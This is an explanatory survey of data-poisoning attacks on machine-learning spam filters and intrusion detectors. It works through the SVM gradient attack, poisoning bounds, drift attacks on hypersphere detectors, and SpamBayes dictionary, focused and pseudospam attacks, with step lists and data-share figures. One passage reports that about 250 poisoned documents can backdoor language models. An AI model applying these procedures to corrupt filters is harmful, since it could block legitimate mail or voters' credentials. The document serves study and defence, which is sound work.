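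According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), there is a large research literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents, and attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Many attackers may also lack access to training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners, and 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 6.6% said that the data were public, while 39.5% let outsiders query the model. Most of the poisoning papers they examined assumed an attacker who could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but that range was uncommon in the survey.

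Those figures fit many business uses of machine learning better than spam filters, which learn from messages that strangers send. Even for those business uses, the figures may understate outsiders' access to training data, because 10% of the practitioners who said outsiders had no access took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources, where someone could tamper with it before collection.

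A second sceptical argument is that real filters have several layers. According to Bursztein, Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other techniques, so a spammer who corrupts one of them still has to get past the rest. The argument is sound if the layers learn from different data, but Google's layers partly shared theirs. Taylor and colleagues wrote that both the reputation scores and the learned rules relied heavily on user reports, so a large enough campaign of false votes could affect both at once.

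Careful labelling should also help, but the most detailed report of poisoning in the 2022 survey was about the people who did the labelling. Five practitioners in that survey thought poisoning was irrelevant to them because people checked their data, and 14 thought so because outsiders couldn't reach it.

The main reply to the sceptics is that organisations are bad at detecting poisoning and have little reason to publicise it. Kaspersky's usual quality measures missed its own attack, and Ramachandran and colleagues argued that existing methods could not detect the vote-rigging accounts they sought. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists attacks on a model's integrity among incidents with no clear means of detection and attribution. Even when someone notices an attack, it may never enter a public record. The Hotmail case became public because Microsoft went to court. Bieringer, McGregor and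 colleagues found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) that the reporting and collection of AI security incidents still lacked practical standards.

Some practitioners wouldn't know to look for poisoning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews in which 24% of machine learning practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks, including poisoning and evasion. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks concerns evasion. Their worry may be justified, but it doesn't show how often these attacks have happened.

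Because poisoning is poorly detected, a low count of incidents could mean either that attacks are rare or that many go unnoticed. For email, the evidence is good enough to conclude that spammers have repeatedly tried to corrupt what large providers' filters learn, at times with more than a million accounts. General surveys could easily miss these attempts because a few companies handle so much of the world's mail. How often the attempts succeeded is unknown. For intrusion detectors, the evidence that attackers could poison the training data still comes mainly from experiments.

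## Which training points does an attacker need, and how many?

An attacker who can get data into a training set still has to decide what to put there. The decision was easy for the filter with one threshold, because spam-labelled messages lower the threshold most when they have the lowest possible score. It isn't obvious which points do the most damage to most other classifiers, since one added point can change how the classifier labels many items.

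### A problem inside a problem

Let X be the clean training set and P the points that the attacker adds. The defender trains on the two together and gets

f_P = the candidate f with the lowest training loss on X and P combined

The attacker wants this classifier to do badly on clean data, and so has to

choose P to maximise the loss of f_P on a clean validation set

The validation set represents the mail or traffic that the classifier will later classify. An attacker with a narrower aim can replace it with the few items relevant to that aim, such as one planned spam message.

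Researchers call this a bilevel problem, because the attacker's maximisation contains the defender's minimisation. Solving it by trial and error is infeasible, because testing each choice of P requires training a classifier on it, and even a single black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a shortcut for the *support vector machine* (SVM), a popular kind of classifier. An SVM separates two categories with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible on either side. In its simplest form it gives an item x the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature, and the sign of the score determines the category. Training penalises examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary. With labels y of +1 and −1, the penalty is the *hinge loss*,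 max(0, 1 − y f(x)). For an example labelled +1, the penalty is 0 if the score is 1 or more, 0.5 if the score is 0.5, and 2 if the score is −1.

The finished boundary depends only on the examples at the edge of the gap or past it, which are the *support vectors*. The score is a weighted sum over them:

f(x) = a₁y₁(x₁·x) + a₂y₂(x₂·x) + … + b

Each weight a_j measures how much example j influences the boundary, and it is zero for examples well outside the gap. If the attacker moves the poisoned point slightly, the point's own term in the score changes, the weights of the other support vectors readjust, and b shifts. As long as the set of support vectors stays the same, the conditions for an optimal SVM give a set of linear equations for these readjustments. Solving them gives the gradient of the validation loss, which is the direction in which to move the point so that the loss rises fastest.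 The attacker doesn't have to retrain the SVM for every direction the point might take.

The attack then works like this:

1. Copy an example from one category and give it the other category's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this point.
3. Compute the gradient of the hinge loss on the validation set.
4. Move the point a small step in that direction and update the SVM.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the loss stops rising noticeably.

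The steps must be small because a large one could change which examples are support vectors, and the equations would no longer hold. If the starting point lies too close to the examples whose label it has taken, it may lose all influence on the boundary, and then the gradient gives no direction to move in. The method uses hinge loss rather than the number of errors because the number of errors changes in jumps. The method may also stop at a local peak, where every small move makes the attack worse even though a better point exists elsewhere. With a straight boundary, the damage can keep growing as the point moves outwards, so the attacker needs a limit on how far it may go.

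Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, with 100 training images each and 500 more for the attacker's validation set. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image, just under 1% of the training data, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The false label alone caused some of this increase, but altering the image caused much more. The finished images looked like blends of the two digits. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled as 1 had straightened to look more like a 1.

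These numbers come from example runs on very small training sets. When the researchers added more poisoned points and averaged over many runs, the error rose steadily with the attacker's share of the data, though results varied a lot between runs. One poisoned image in 100,000 would presumably raise the error far less.

The attacker in these experiments also knew the exact training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. They suggest that a real attacker could collect a *substitute training set* from the same source, train an SVM on it, use that SVM to compute the poisoned point, and send the point to the real system. They didn't test this, so their results describe a worst case. This method should work best when both sets are large, because two large samples from the same source produce similar classifiers. But a large training set also reduces the influence of each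 poisoned point.

### Points that match no real message

Another advantage of attacking digits was that each pixel is one feature, so any list of 784 brightness values is an image the attacker can submit. With email, if the features record whether each word is present, only the values 0 and 1 correspond to real messages, but following the gradient may lead to values such as 0.4 for "refinance" and −0.2 for "meeting". The attacker can round each value to 0 or 1, but the resulting message may do much less damage. Biggio and colleagues did not solve the general problem of turning such points back into real data.

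Attackers face the same problem with network traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) describes each web request by the three-byte sequences it contains. There are 256³, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences, and their frequencies can't vary freely because neighbouring sequences overlap. A request that contains "abcd", for example, contains both "abc" and "bcd". Fogla and Lee showed in 2006 that finding the real sequence of bytes closest to a desired point is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

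An attacker can settle for an approximation of the best attack point. Kloft and Laskov proved that a best point can always be written as a weighted combination of the training requests and the direction in which the attacker wants to push the detector. They therefore joined copies of real requests in roughly the right proportions. The attacker can put the joined copies where the web server will ignore them, such as in the body of a type of request that doesn't need one. The resulting requests can be very long, which makes them conspicuous and uses up the attacker's resources.

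### How much poison can any learner tolerate?

The number of points an attacker needs depends on the learning algorithm, but some limits apply to all of them. Barreno and colleagues trace the earliest theoretical work on the question to Kearns and Li, who proved in 1993 that no algorithm can in general guarantee an error rate below ε once the attacker controls a share of the training set equal to

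α = ε/(1 + ε)

For an error rate of 5%, this is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) attributes the setting to work by Valiant in 1985. Each training example is honest with probability 1 − α. Otherwise, the attacker chooses both the item and its label.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose newsletters make up 5% of a company's mail and its users consider them ham, but the filter has no prior information about this. The training set has 2,000 honest messages, including 100 newsletters labelled ham, and the attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled spam. The training set would look the same if newsletters were really spam and the attacker had added the 100 labelled ham. However the filter classifies newsletters, it will be wrong in one of these two cases, and in that case it will misclassify 5% of the mail. The attacker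 wrote 100 of the 2,100 training messages, or 4.8%.

In general, the attacker's examples have to equal the honest examples of the disputed kind in number, so α = (1 − α)ε, which gives α = ε/(1 + ε). Collecting more data doesn't help, because both groups grow at the same rate. The filter needs another source of information, such as a set of messages known to be clean.

Random labeling mistakes do much less harm than false labels chosen by an attacker. If each label is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others, many algorithms can be adapted to learn well as long as that probability is below one half. Random errors are spread over all the mail, so correct labels outnumber them in every part of it, while an attacker can concentrate false labels where they do the most harm.

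Learning gets difficult even before the attacker's share of the training data reaches the limit of ε/(1 + ε). *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the share is Δ below that limit, the learner needs at least ε/Δ² + d/Δ training examples, up to a constant factor, where d measures how varied the candidate functions are. With ε at 5%, the first term is about 860 when the attacker controls 4% of the data and about 130,000 when the attacker controls 4.7%.

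A particular algorithm can also fail when the attacker controls far less of the data than the theoretical limit. Kearns and Li's formula rules out a guarantee of less than 15% error only when the attacker controls at least 13% of the data, yet the SVMs that Biggio and colleagues attacked reached 15% error when the attacker controlled less than 1%. Some of that gap may be due to the small training sets, but a defender can't conclude from the formula that a smaller share is safe.

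### Dragging a detector towards an intrusion

Kearns and Li considered a single training set, but many detectors retrain repeatedly. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues worked out how an attacker could exploit retraining in a very simple detector. The detector treats each observation as a point in space, draws a sphere (a *hypersphere* if there are more than three features) of fixed radius R around the mean of its training points, and flags anything outside. After each round, it retrains on all the points it has accepted so far, excluding those it flagged.

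The attacker wants the detector to accept an intrusion at a point G, which lies outside the sphere. The attacker sends points that the detector accepts and that move the mean towards G. Sending the intrusion itself would not help, because the detector would flag it and not train on it. Points farther from the centre move the mean more, so the best place for them is where the line from the centre to G crosses the sphere's boundary. Retraining moves the sphere closer to G, and the attacker can then start again from the new boundary.

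Suppose at first that the attacker writes all the training data, and let M_i be the total number of points after round i. The points added in round i all lie one radius from the current centre, and the older points have their mean at that centre. The mean therefore moves by a fraction of a radius equal to the new points' share of the total:

shift in round i = (M_i − M_(i−1)) / M_i = 1 − M_(i−1)/M_i

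The first round moves the centre by a whole radius, because there are no older points to hold it back. Adding up T rounds gives the total displacement D, measured in radii:

D = T − [M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_(T−1)/M_T]

An attacker who starts with one point and uses M altogether has ratios in the brackets that multiply to 1/M. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so the attacker should multiply the total by the same factor in every round. Each ratio is then M^(−1/(T−1)), and the most the attacker can achieve is

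D = T − (T − 1) × M^(−1/(T−1))

Solving for M gives the least effort that could produce a displacement D in T rounds:

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

The detector will accept an intrusion four radii from the original centre once the centre has moved three radii. Moving it that far in four rounds takes 3³, or 27, points, sent in batches of 1, 2, 6 and 18. With ten rounds the bound falls to (9/7)⁹, or about 9.6, and as the number of rounds grows it approaches e^(D−1), or about 7.4. Three rounds are never enough, however many points the attacker sends, because no round can move the centre by more than one radius and only the first can move it that far.

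An attacker who spreads the attack over more rounds needs fewer points, because a large early batch makes the mean harder to move later. The two lower figures are slightly too low, since nobody can send a fraction of a point. With unlimited time, the best plan is to send one point per round, which moves the centre by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … radii. That sum first exceeds 3 at the 11th point.

A handful of points is enough here only because the detector has no honest data at all. If it starts with N clean points, sending one point at a time moves the centre by 1/(N + 1), then 1/(N + 2), and so on. After M points the sum is at most ln(1 + M/N), and so

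M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean training points, the attacker needs to add about 1,718 points to move the centre by one radius and about 6,389 to move it by two. The attacker's points then make up 63% of the training data in the first case and 86% in the second. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance, which seems to favour the defender.

### What happens when the detector forgets

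This encouraging result depends on the detector never discarding a point. Such a detector would adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the traffic, which would defeat the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied a detector that keeps a fixed number of points, n, and removes one whenever it accepts a new one.

The simplest version to analyse removes a point's worth of the current average. If the attacker's new point lies one radius from the centre, the centre moves by 1/n of a radius, and the next point moves it by 1/n again. The old data never get any heavier, so after i attack points

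D = i/n

With n at 1,000, an attacker needs 2,000 points to move the centre by two radii, compared with 6,389 if the detector kept every point. Moving it by five radii takes 5,000 points, compared with more than 147,000. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point isn't much better, because the attacker knows in advance which point the detector will remove.

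The detector could instead remove the old point nearest to the new one. This rule looks safer because clustered attack points would mostly replace each other, leaving the honest points in place. The attacker's best reply is to find, for each training point, the region of space that is closer to it than to any other training point, since a new point anywhere in that region will replace it. The attacker then calculates which replacement would shift the mean furthest and sends that point.

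Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack against a detector with 100 training points and 2 to 100 features. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and moved faster with more features. With few features, the nearest-point rule did about as well as keeping everything, but with many it did worse than removing the average. Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint of the same title gives a rough explanation. If n regions evenly fill a sphere of radius R, each has a radius of about R × n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. For 100 points, that is a tenth of R with two features but 95% of R with 100 features. With 100 features, the attacker can therefore place a new point almost a full radius away from the one it replaces.

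A larger n slows all these attacks down. It also slows the detector's response to honest change.

### When honest traffic pushes back

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a working network, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back towards its original position. Let α be the attacker's share of the new training points. (Kloft and Laskov use a different letter for it.) For the detector that removes the average, an attack point pushes the centre outwards by 1/n of a radius, and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

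(1/n) × [α − (1 − α)D]

The push is constant, but the pull gets stronger as the centre moves away. They balance when

D = α/(1 − α)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by no more than about 0.053 of a radius, even after years of trying. With 20% of the data the limit is a quarter of a radius, and with 50% it is one radius. Random variation could move the centre slightly past these limits, but Kloft and Laskov proved that this variation shrinks to zero as the number of stored points grows.

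Solving the formula for the attacker's share shows that the smallest share that can achieve a displacement D is D/(1 + D). This has the same form as Kearns and Li's ε/(1 + ε) because in both cases the attacker has to supply enough examples to balance a pull from the honest ones.

The table compares the three situations for a detector with 1,000 points.

| Displacement needed, in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed if it keeps only 1,000 | Share needed if honest data keep arriving |
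|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 62 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67% |

The last column assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the sphere has moved. A real detector would flag honest traffic that fell outside the sphere and stop learning from it, which would weaken that traffic's pull on the sphere and let the attacker move it faster. The assumption is harmless for small displacements but unrealistic for a displacement of two radii.

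Kloft and Laskov dealt with this by putting a cap on false alarms. If the detector flags more than a share φ of the honest traffic, the operators restore the original centre and the attack has failed. The expected displacement then cannot exceed

[α + φ(1 − α)] / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)]

For an attacker with 15% of the data and a cap of 0.5%, this is 0.182 of a radius, compared with 0.176 if the detector accepted all honest points. The proof assumes that honest traffic is spread evenly on both sides of the centre along the line of the attack. Honest traffic won't always be spread this way, but the formulas still predicted the experimental results well.

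### Tests with web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany and sampled 2,950 of them. For the intrusions, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code) from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit.

In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all the new data, and the detector kept 250 requests and used the nearest-point rule. The attacker needed to send between 5 and about 88 requests (2% to 35% of the number kept) before the detector accepted an exploit. Progress was about half as fast as theory predicted for removing the average. Kloft and Laskov attributed this to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into real requests.

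They then calculated what share of the traffic the attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. They trained the detector on 1,000 requests and set its radius to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%. All 20 exploits lay close to the sphere, between 0.058 and 0.179 of a radius outside it. The required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

Simulated attacks on the nearest and the farthest exploit agreed with these predictions. For the nearest, with a predicted share of 5.5%, the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. For the farthest, with a predicted share of 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The researchers also measured how many honest requests the detector flagged during such attacks, and concluded that a cap of 0.5% would give protection without constantly interrupting the retraining.

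This is good evidence that the formulas work, but only for one simple detector and one institute's traffic. The distances are perhaps the more important finding, because they are so short that the exponential formula offers much less protection than it seemed to. To move the centre by 0.179 of a radius, an attacker needs 179 points against a detector that stores 1,000 and about 196 against one that starts with 1,000 and never discards any. Exponential growth in the number of points needed protects against intrusions that look very different from normal traffic, but the intrusions in this experiment did not look very different.

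### Number or share?

Most of these results depend on the attacker's share of the data, which determines how many points the attacker needs. On a site that trains on 1,000 honest requests a day, an attacker who wants 15% of the data needs to send only about 176 requests a day. With a million honest requests a day, the attacker has to send about 176,000 and keep sending them, because the centre drifts back when the attack stops. Kloft and Laskov thought that this could make the attack impractical on busy sites.

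One recent result seems to contradict this. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could implant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. The number stayed roughly constant even though the larger models had trained on far more text, so the share of the training data that the attacker needed to poison was smaller for larger models.

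The result doesn't transfer directly to filters and detectors. A backdoor depends on a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean data. In the newsletter example, the attacker had to match 100 honest newsletters; if there had been none, a few poisoned ones would have had nothing to outweigh. Adding more honest text to the training set doesn't help the defender if none of it contains the trigger. No honest message carried the date that triggered Kaspersky's backdoor, which may be why it needed so much less of the data than the ordinary attack. An attacker who wants a filter to block everyday mail has to outweigh the everyday mail already in its training data. Language models are also much larger than the classifiers in this section and can memorise rare exceptions, whereas a sphere with a fixed radius can't make an exception for one point.

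Still, the distinction between common and rare patterns applies to word-counting filters too. Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages, and a product name appears in 10 of the ham and none of the spam. Adding ten spam-labelled messages that contain the name, 0.5% of the resulting training set, raises its raw score from 0 to about 0.5. If the name had appeared in 500 of the ham messages, the same change would have taken 1,000 added messages, a third of the resulting training set.

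## How can email labelled as spam make a filter block legitimate mail?

Ten poisoned messages can distort the score of a product name that appears in ten legitimate ones. One distorted score rarely gets a message blocked, because SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words to classify each message. An attacker has to change many scores to block legitimate mail, and some words' scores are much easier to change than others.

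### From word scores to a verdict

SpamBayes starts from a word's raw score, which compares how common the word is in spam and in ham, and then smooths it. If N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word w, the smoothed score is

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × raw score of w] / [s + N(w)]

Here x is a preset value and s is its weight, measured in messages. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. The filter therefore treats every word as if it had appeared in one extra message that was neither spam nor ham. A word that has appeared once in spam and never in ham has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75.

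To classify a new message, the program ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and takes up to 150 of the rest, starting with those furthest from 0.5. It combines their scores by a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests. Let n be the number of words used, p the product of their scores, and L = −ln p. If the scores were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance of a product as small as p would be

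A = p × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

When A is close to 0, the scores are too low to be a coincidence, which points to ham. The program repeats the calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w) and gets a second chance, B, which is close to 0 when the scores are suspiciously high. The message score is

I = (1 + A − B)/2

Clear ham has A near 0 and B near 1, so I is near 0. For clear spam, I is near 1. If the words conflict strongly, A and B are both small and I is near 0.5. The program compares I with the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 to label the message ham, "unsure" or spam.

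### Rare words change sides first

Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a client's surname appears in 5 of the ham and none of the spam. The surname's raw score is 0 and its smoothed score is 0.5/6, or 0.083. An attacker sends 100 messages that contain the surname, and the filter trains on them as spam. The surname now appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, which is 1.96% of the spam, compared with 0.1% of the ham. Its raw score rises to 0.951 and its smoothed score to about 0.947, although the attacker wrote only 1% of the training set.

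The same 100 messages have much less effect on a common word. If "meeting" appears in 1,000 of the ham messages and 50 of the spam, its raw score rises only from 0.048 to about 0.128, and smoothing hardly changes either number. The attacker would need almost 1,200 messages to raise the score to 0.5.

The table gives smoothed scores for these two words and for a third that the filter has never seen.

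| Attack messages containing the word | Never seen before | In 5 ham, 0 spam | In 1,000 ham, 50 spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.500 | 0.053 |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.788 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.129 |

An attacker can most easily corrupt the scores of words that are new to the filter. Before the attack, these words score exactly 0.5, so the filter ignores them. After five attack messages containing them, the filter treats them as strong evidence of spam.

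A filter might score a legitimate message on ten words, five rare ones like the surname and five common ones like "meeting". Before the attack, the message's score is almost exactly 0. After 100 attack messages containing all ten words, A is 0.39 and B is 0.06, so the score is 0.67 and the filter marks the message "unsure". If seven of the words are rare and three are common, the score rises to 0.94. The three common words still lower the score, but not enough to keep the message out of the spam folder.

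Nelson traced this weakness to two assumptions in the filter's design. The filter estimates each word's score separately, as if words occurred independently, and only the words present in a message affect its classification. As a result, the scores of rare words are based on very little data. Smoothing gives little protection here because its preset value has the weight of only one message. It does protect against a different trick, in which a single word that has appeared only in ham gets a spam message into the inbox.

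### Why send every word?

An attacker usually doesn't know what the victim's next legitimate message will say. Nelson and colleagues represented what the attacker knows as a list of probabilities, one for each word that might appear in that message. The attacker wants the attack message that most raises the legitimate message's expected spam score.

The best attack follows from two observations. Adding a word to an attack message changes only that word's score, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. If both are true, an extra word can only help the attacker, so the best attack message contains every word that might appear in the victim's mail.

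At one extreme, an attacker who knows nothing about the next legitimate message does best to include every possible word in the attack email. That is impossible, but a dictionary of the victim's language comes close. This *dictionary attack* is an indiscriminate availability attack. At the other extreme, an attacker who knows exactly what the legitimate message will say can include only its words, which works just as well as including every possible word and makes the attack email much shorter. This *focused attack* is the targeted version.

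The argument is slightly too strong, as Nelson showed two years later. One exception can occur when the filter has trained on much more spam than ham. Suppose it has trained on 1,000 ham and 7,999 spam messages, and a word appears in one ham message and no spam. One attack message containing the word lowers the word's score from 0.25 to 0.241, while a message without it leaves the score at 0.25. The extra occurrence raises the raw score a little, but it also reduces how far the filter adjusts that score towards 0.5, and here the second effect is larger. With the default settings, this can happen only when spam outnumbers ham by more than seven to one, and the necessary ratio grows with every attack message.

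The other exception comes from the rule that ignores words scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a short message with two informative words, scoring 0.12 and 0.39, has a combined score of 0.16, so the filter marks it "unsure". If an attack raises the second word's score to 0.41, the filter ignores that word, and the message's score drops to 0.12. The message then reaches the inbox, even though the attack was meant to block it. This can't happen to a message with more than 150 informative words, because another word replaces the one that drops out.

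Both exceptions are real but minor. None of Nelson's experiments had enough surplus spam for the first to occur, and a few words that have the opposite effect matter little to an attacker who sends whole dictionaries.

### The dictionary attack in tests

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a collection of 92,189 messages built around the email of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus attack messages labelled as spam. They measured how the filter classified legitimate messages that it hadn't trained on.

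One version of the attack used the 98,568 words in the dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. When 101 attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A simulation of the ideal attack, which raised the count of every possible word, soon caused the filter to misclassify practically all legitimate mail.

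In Nelson's later results for the same share, the Usenet list caused 37% of ham to be misclassified, the Aspell dictionary 18% and the ideal attack 96%, counting mail marked "unsure" as misclassified. The Usenet list was probably more effective than the dictionary because its words were closer to those people use in email. About 26,600 of them appeared in the TREC corpus, compared with 16,100 of the dictionary's. Even the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words caused 19% of ham to be misclassified, about the same as the full dictionary, which has about four times as many words.

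Those totals combine mail marked "unsure", which the user may still see, with mail sent to the spam folder. Barreno and colleagues reported the two separately for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages, in which 1% is about ten attack messages.

| Attack | Ham accepted | Ham marked unsure | Ham marked as spam | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
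| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The poisoned filter catches more spam than the clean one, because the attack raises the scores of words in all kinds of mail. An owner who checked only how much spam reached the inbox would conclude that the filter had improved.

The Usenet list also did more damage in this smaller inbox than in the larger ones, with 53% of ham misclassified. This is probably because a small inbox contains fewer of its owner's words, so more of the words in new legitimate mail are unfamiliar to the filter and their scores are easy to corrupt. However, Nelson compared inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages, with different proportions of spam, and found little difference in the attack's effect.

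### One per cent of the messages, most of the words

The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because an attack message that contains a whole dictionary is enormous. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that when attack messages were 2% of the training set, those built from the Usenet list contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined. Those built from the Aspell dictionary contained 7 times as many.

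Readers of the SpamBayes mailing list noticed the same problem soon after the paper appeared. In *interesting paper*, a message to the list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the attack messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. He thought the attack was very similar to one in a 2004 report from Dalhousie University, and said he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. That report, by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, contains the two tests of padded spam that Virus Bulletin described.

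A size limit makes the attack harder. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the TREC corpus had more than 5,000 tokens, so a filter could exclude longer messages from training and lose little legitimate mail. An attacker would then need 18 messages to include all 90,000 Usenet words once. Putting every word into about 100 messages, as in the original attack, would take about 1,800 messages, or roughly 15% of the resulting training set instead of 1%.

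But the attacker can use fewer than 100 copies of every word. Five copies of the split list take 90 messages, still less than 1% of the training set. By the earlier arithmetic, that is enough to give a new word a score of 0.917 and raise the client's surname to about 0.5, where the filter ignores it. This milder attack would block less mail than the original, though nobody seems to have measured how much less. Nelson also warned that the creators of the TREC corpus had removed many attachments, so real legitimate messages may be longer than those in his tests, and a strict limit would exclude more of them.

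Mason also thought it was worth adopting a defence proposed by Nelson and colleagues, which excludes messages from training if they make a test filter less accurate. Van Gasse (2008), replying under the same title, said he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand. Intuition probably works against a message containing 90,000 unrelated words, since anyone who opened it would see that it was strange, but it doesn't help people whose filters train automatically.

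Some spammers may have tried the attack. Nelson reproduced four messages that his colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010. The messages were strings of loosely related or unrelated words and advertised nothing, and he thought they might be attacks on a filter. But they were far shorter than a dictionary, and he had not seen them in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial filter. The senders might equally have been testing which words got through.

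### The focused attack in tests

A focused attack doesn't need very long messages, because the attacker wants to block only one target. Nelson and colleagues imagined a company that wants a rival's bid to go to the customer's spam folder. The company sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. If bids follow a standard template, the company can also guess many of the other words in the bid.

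In the 2008 experiment, the filter trained on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and each attack targeted one of 20 legitimate messages chosen at random. The simulated attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target correctly, and put the correct guesses into every attack message. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and 50% of the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.

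The attack works with partial knowledge because including a word in the attack messages raises its spam score much more than leaving it out lowers it. Every attack message adds to the total amount of spam, so a word that the attacker leaves out appears in a smaller share of spam and its score falls slightly. With 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, the score of a word that appears in 50 of each drops from 0.5 to 0.495 after 100 attack messages that omit it. In the earlier example, 100 attack messages containing the client's surname raised its score from 0.083 to 0.947.

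The attack looked considerably stronger in Nelson's later tests. When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set and the attacker knew half of the target's words, the filter misclassified the target more than 90% of the time. Besides changing the size of the inbox, Nelson had the attacker know exactly half of the words every time, rather than half on average, and used only targets with more than 100 tokens. He considered the new set-up more accurate. But if short messages are harder to block, leaving them out raises the success rate, and the rate for a two-line email may be closer to the older figure.

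Barreno and colleagues showed that the attack's success depends heavily on how much of the target message the attacker knows, again using inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination. When the attacker knew 10% of the words, 78% of the targets still reached the inbox. That share fell to 30% when the attacker knew 30% of the words, to about 6% at 50%, and to zero at 90%. At 50%, the filter marked 71% of the targets "unsure" and 23% as spam. At 90%, it marked 79% as spam, so an attacker who wants the victim to miss a message completely needs to know most of what it will say.

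The attack is easier when a sender's emails follow a template. Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017), in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, tried it on emails from Helios, an online voting system. Helios uses a template to email each voter the credentials needed to vote, and does nothing if a voter never responds. Someone who blocks those emails for one candidate's supporters could influence the result without tampering with the voting system.

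Jonker and colleagues trained Bogofilter, a filter that uses the same learning method as SpamBayes, on the Enron emails. They set up four elections, took three genuine administrative emails from each, and added 40 generated attack messages one at a time. The attack messages mixed words from the Helios template with typical spam words such as "wholesale" and "subsidiary". After adding each message, they checked how the filter classified the genuine emails. A few attack messages drastically increased the genuine emails' spam scores, and Jonker and colleagues concluded that the attack can easily suppress them.

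This experiment is independent evidence that the focused attack works on a second filter, but it ran in an isolated environment without human users. For the attack to work in an election, the attacker must know which voters to target. Those voters must mark the attack messages as spam or let the filter learn automatically, and must not notice that their invitation never came. A voter can defeat the attack by adding the election's address to a list of approved senders.

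### Attack mail that users label as ham

To the dictionary and focused attacks, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Misleading Learners*, added one that uses ham labels to get spam into the inbox. Nelson calls it a *pseudospam* attack and describes how it works:

1. The spammer takes the headers of the spam they intend to send later.
2. They attach these headers to harmless text, such as a newspaper article or an ordinary email.
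3. Some recipients see nothing for sale and label the messages as ham, or fail to correct the filter when it does so.
4. The filter retrains and learns that these headers are strong evidence of ham.
5. The spammer sends the real spam with the same headers.

In Nelson's tests, SpamBayes was trained on 10,000 messages. Before the attack, it let through or marked "unsure" about 10% of the target spam. That share rose to more than 80% when pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, and approached 90% when pseudospam made up somewhat less than 10%. The attack had little effect on legitimate mail or on other people's spam, which rarely had the same headers, so users would have little reason to suspect the filter had changed until the spam arrived.

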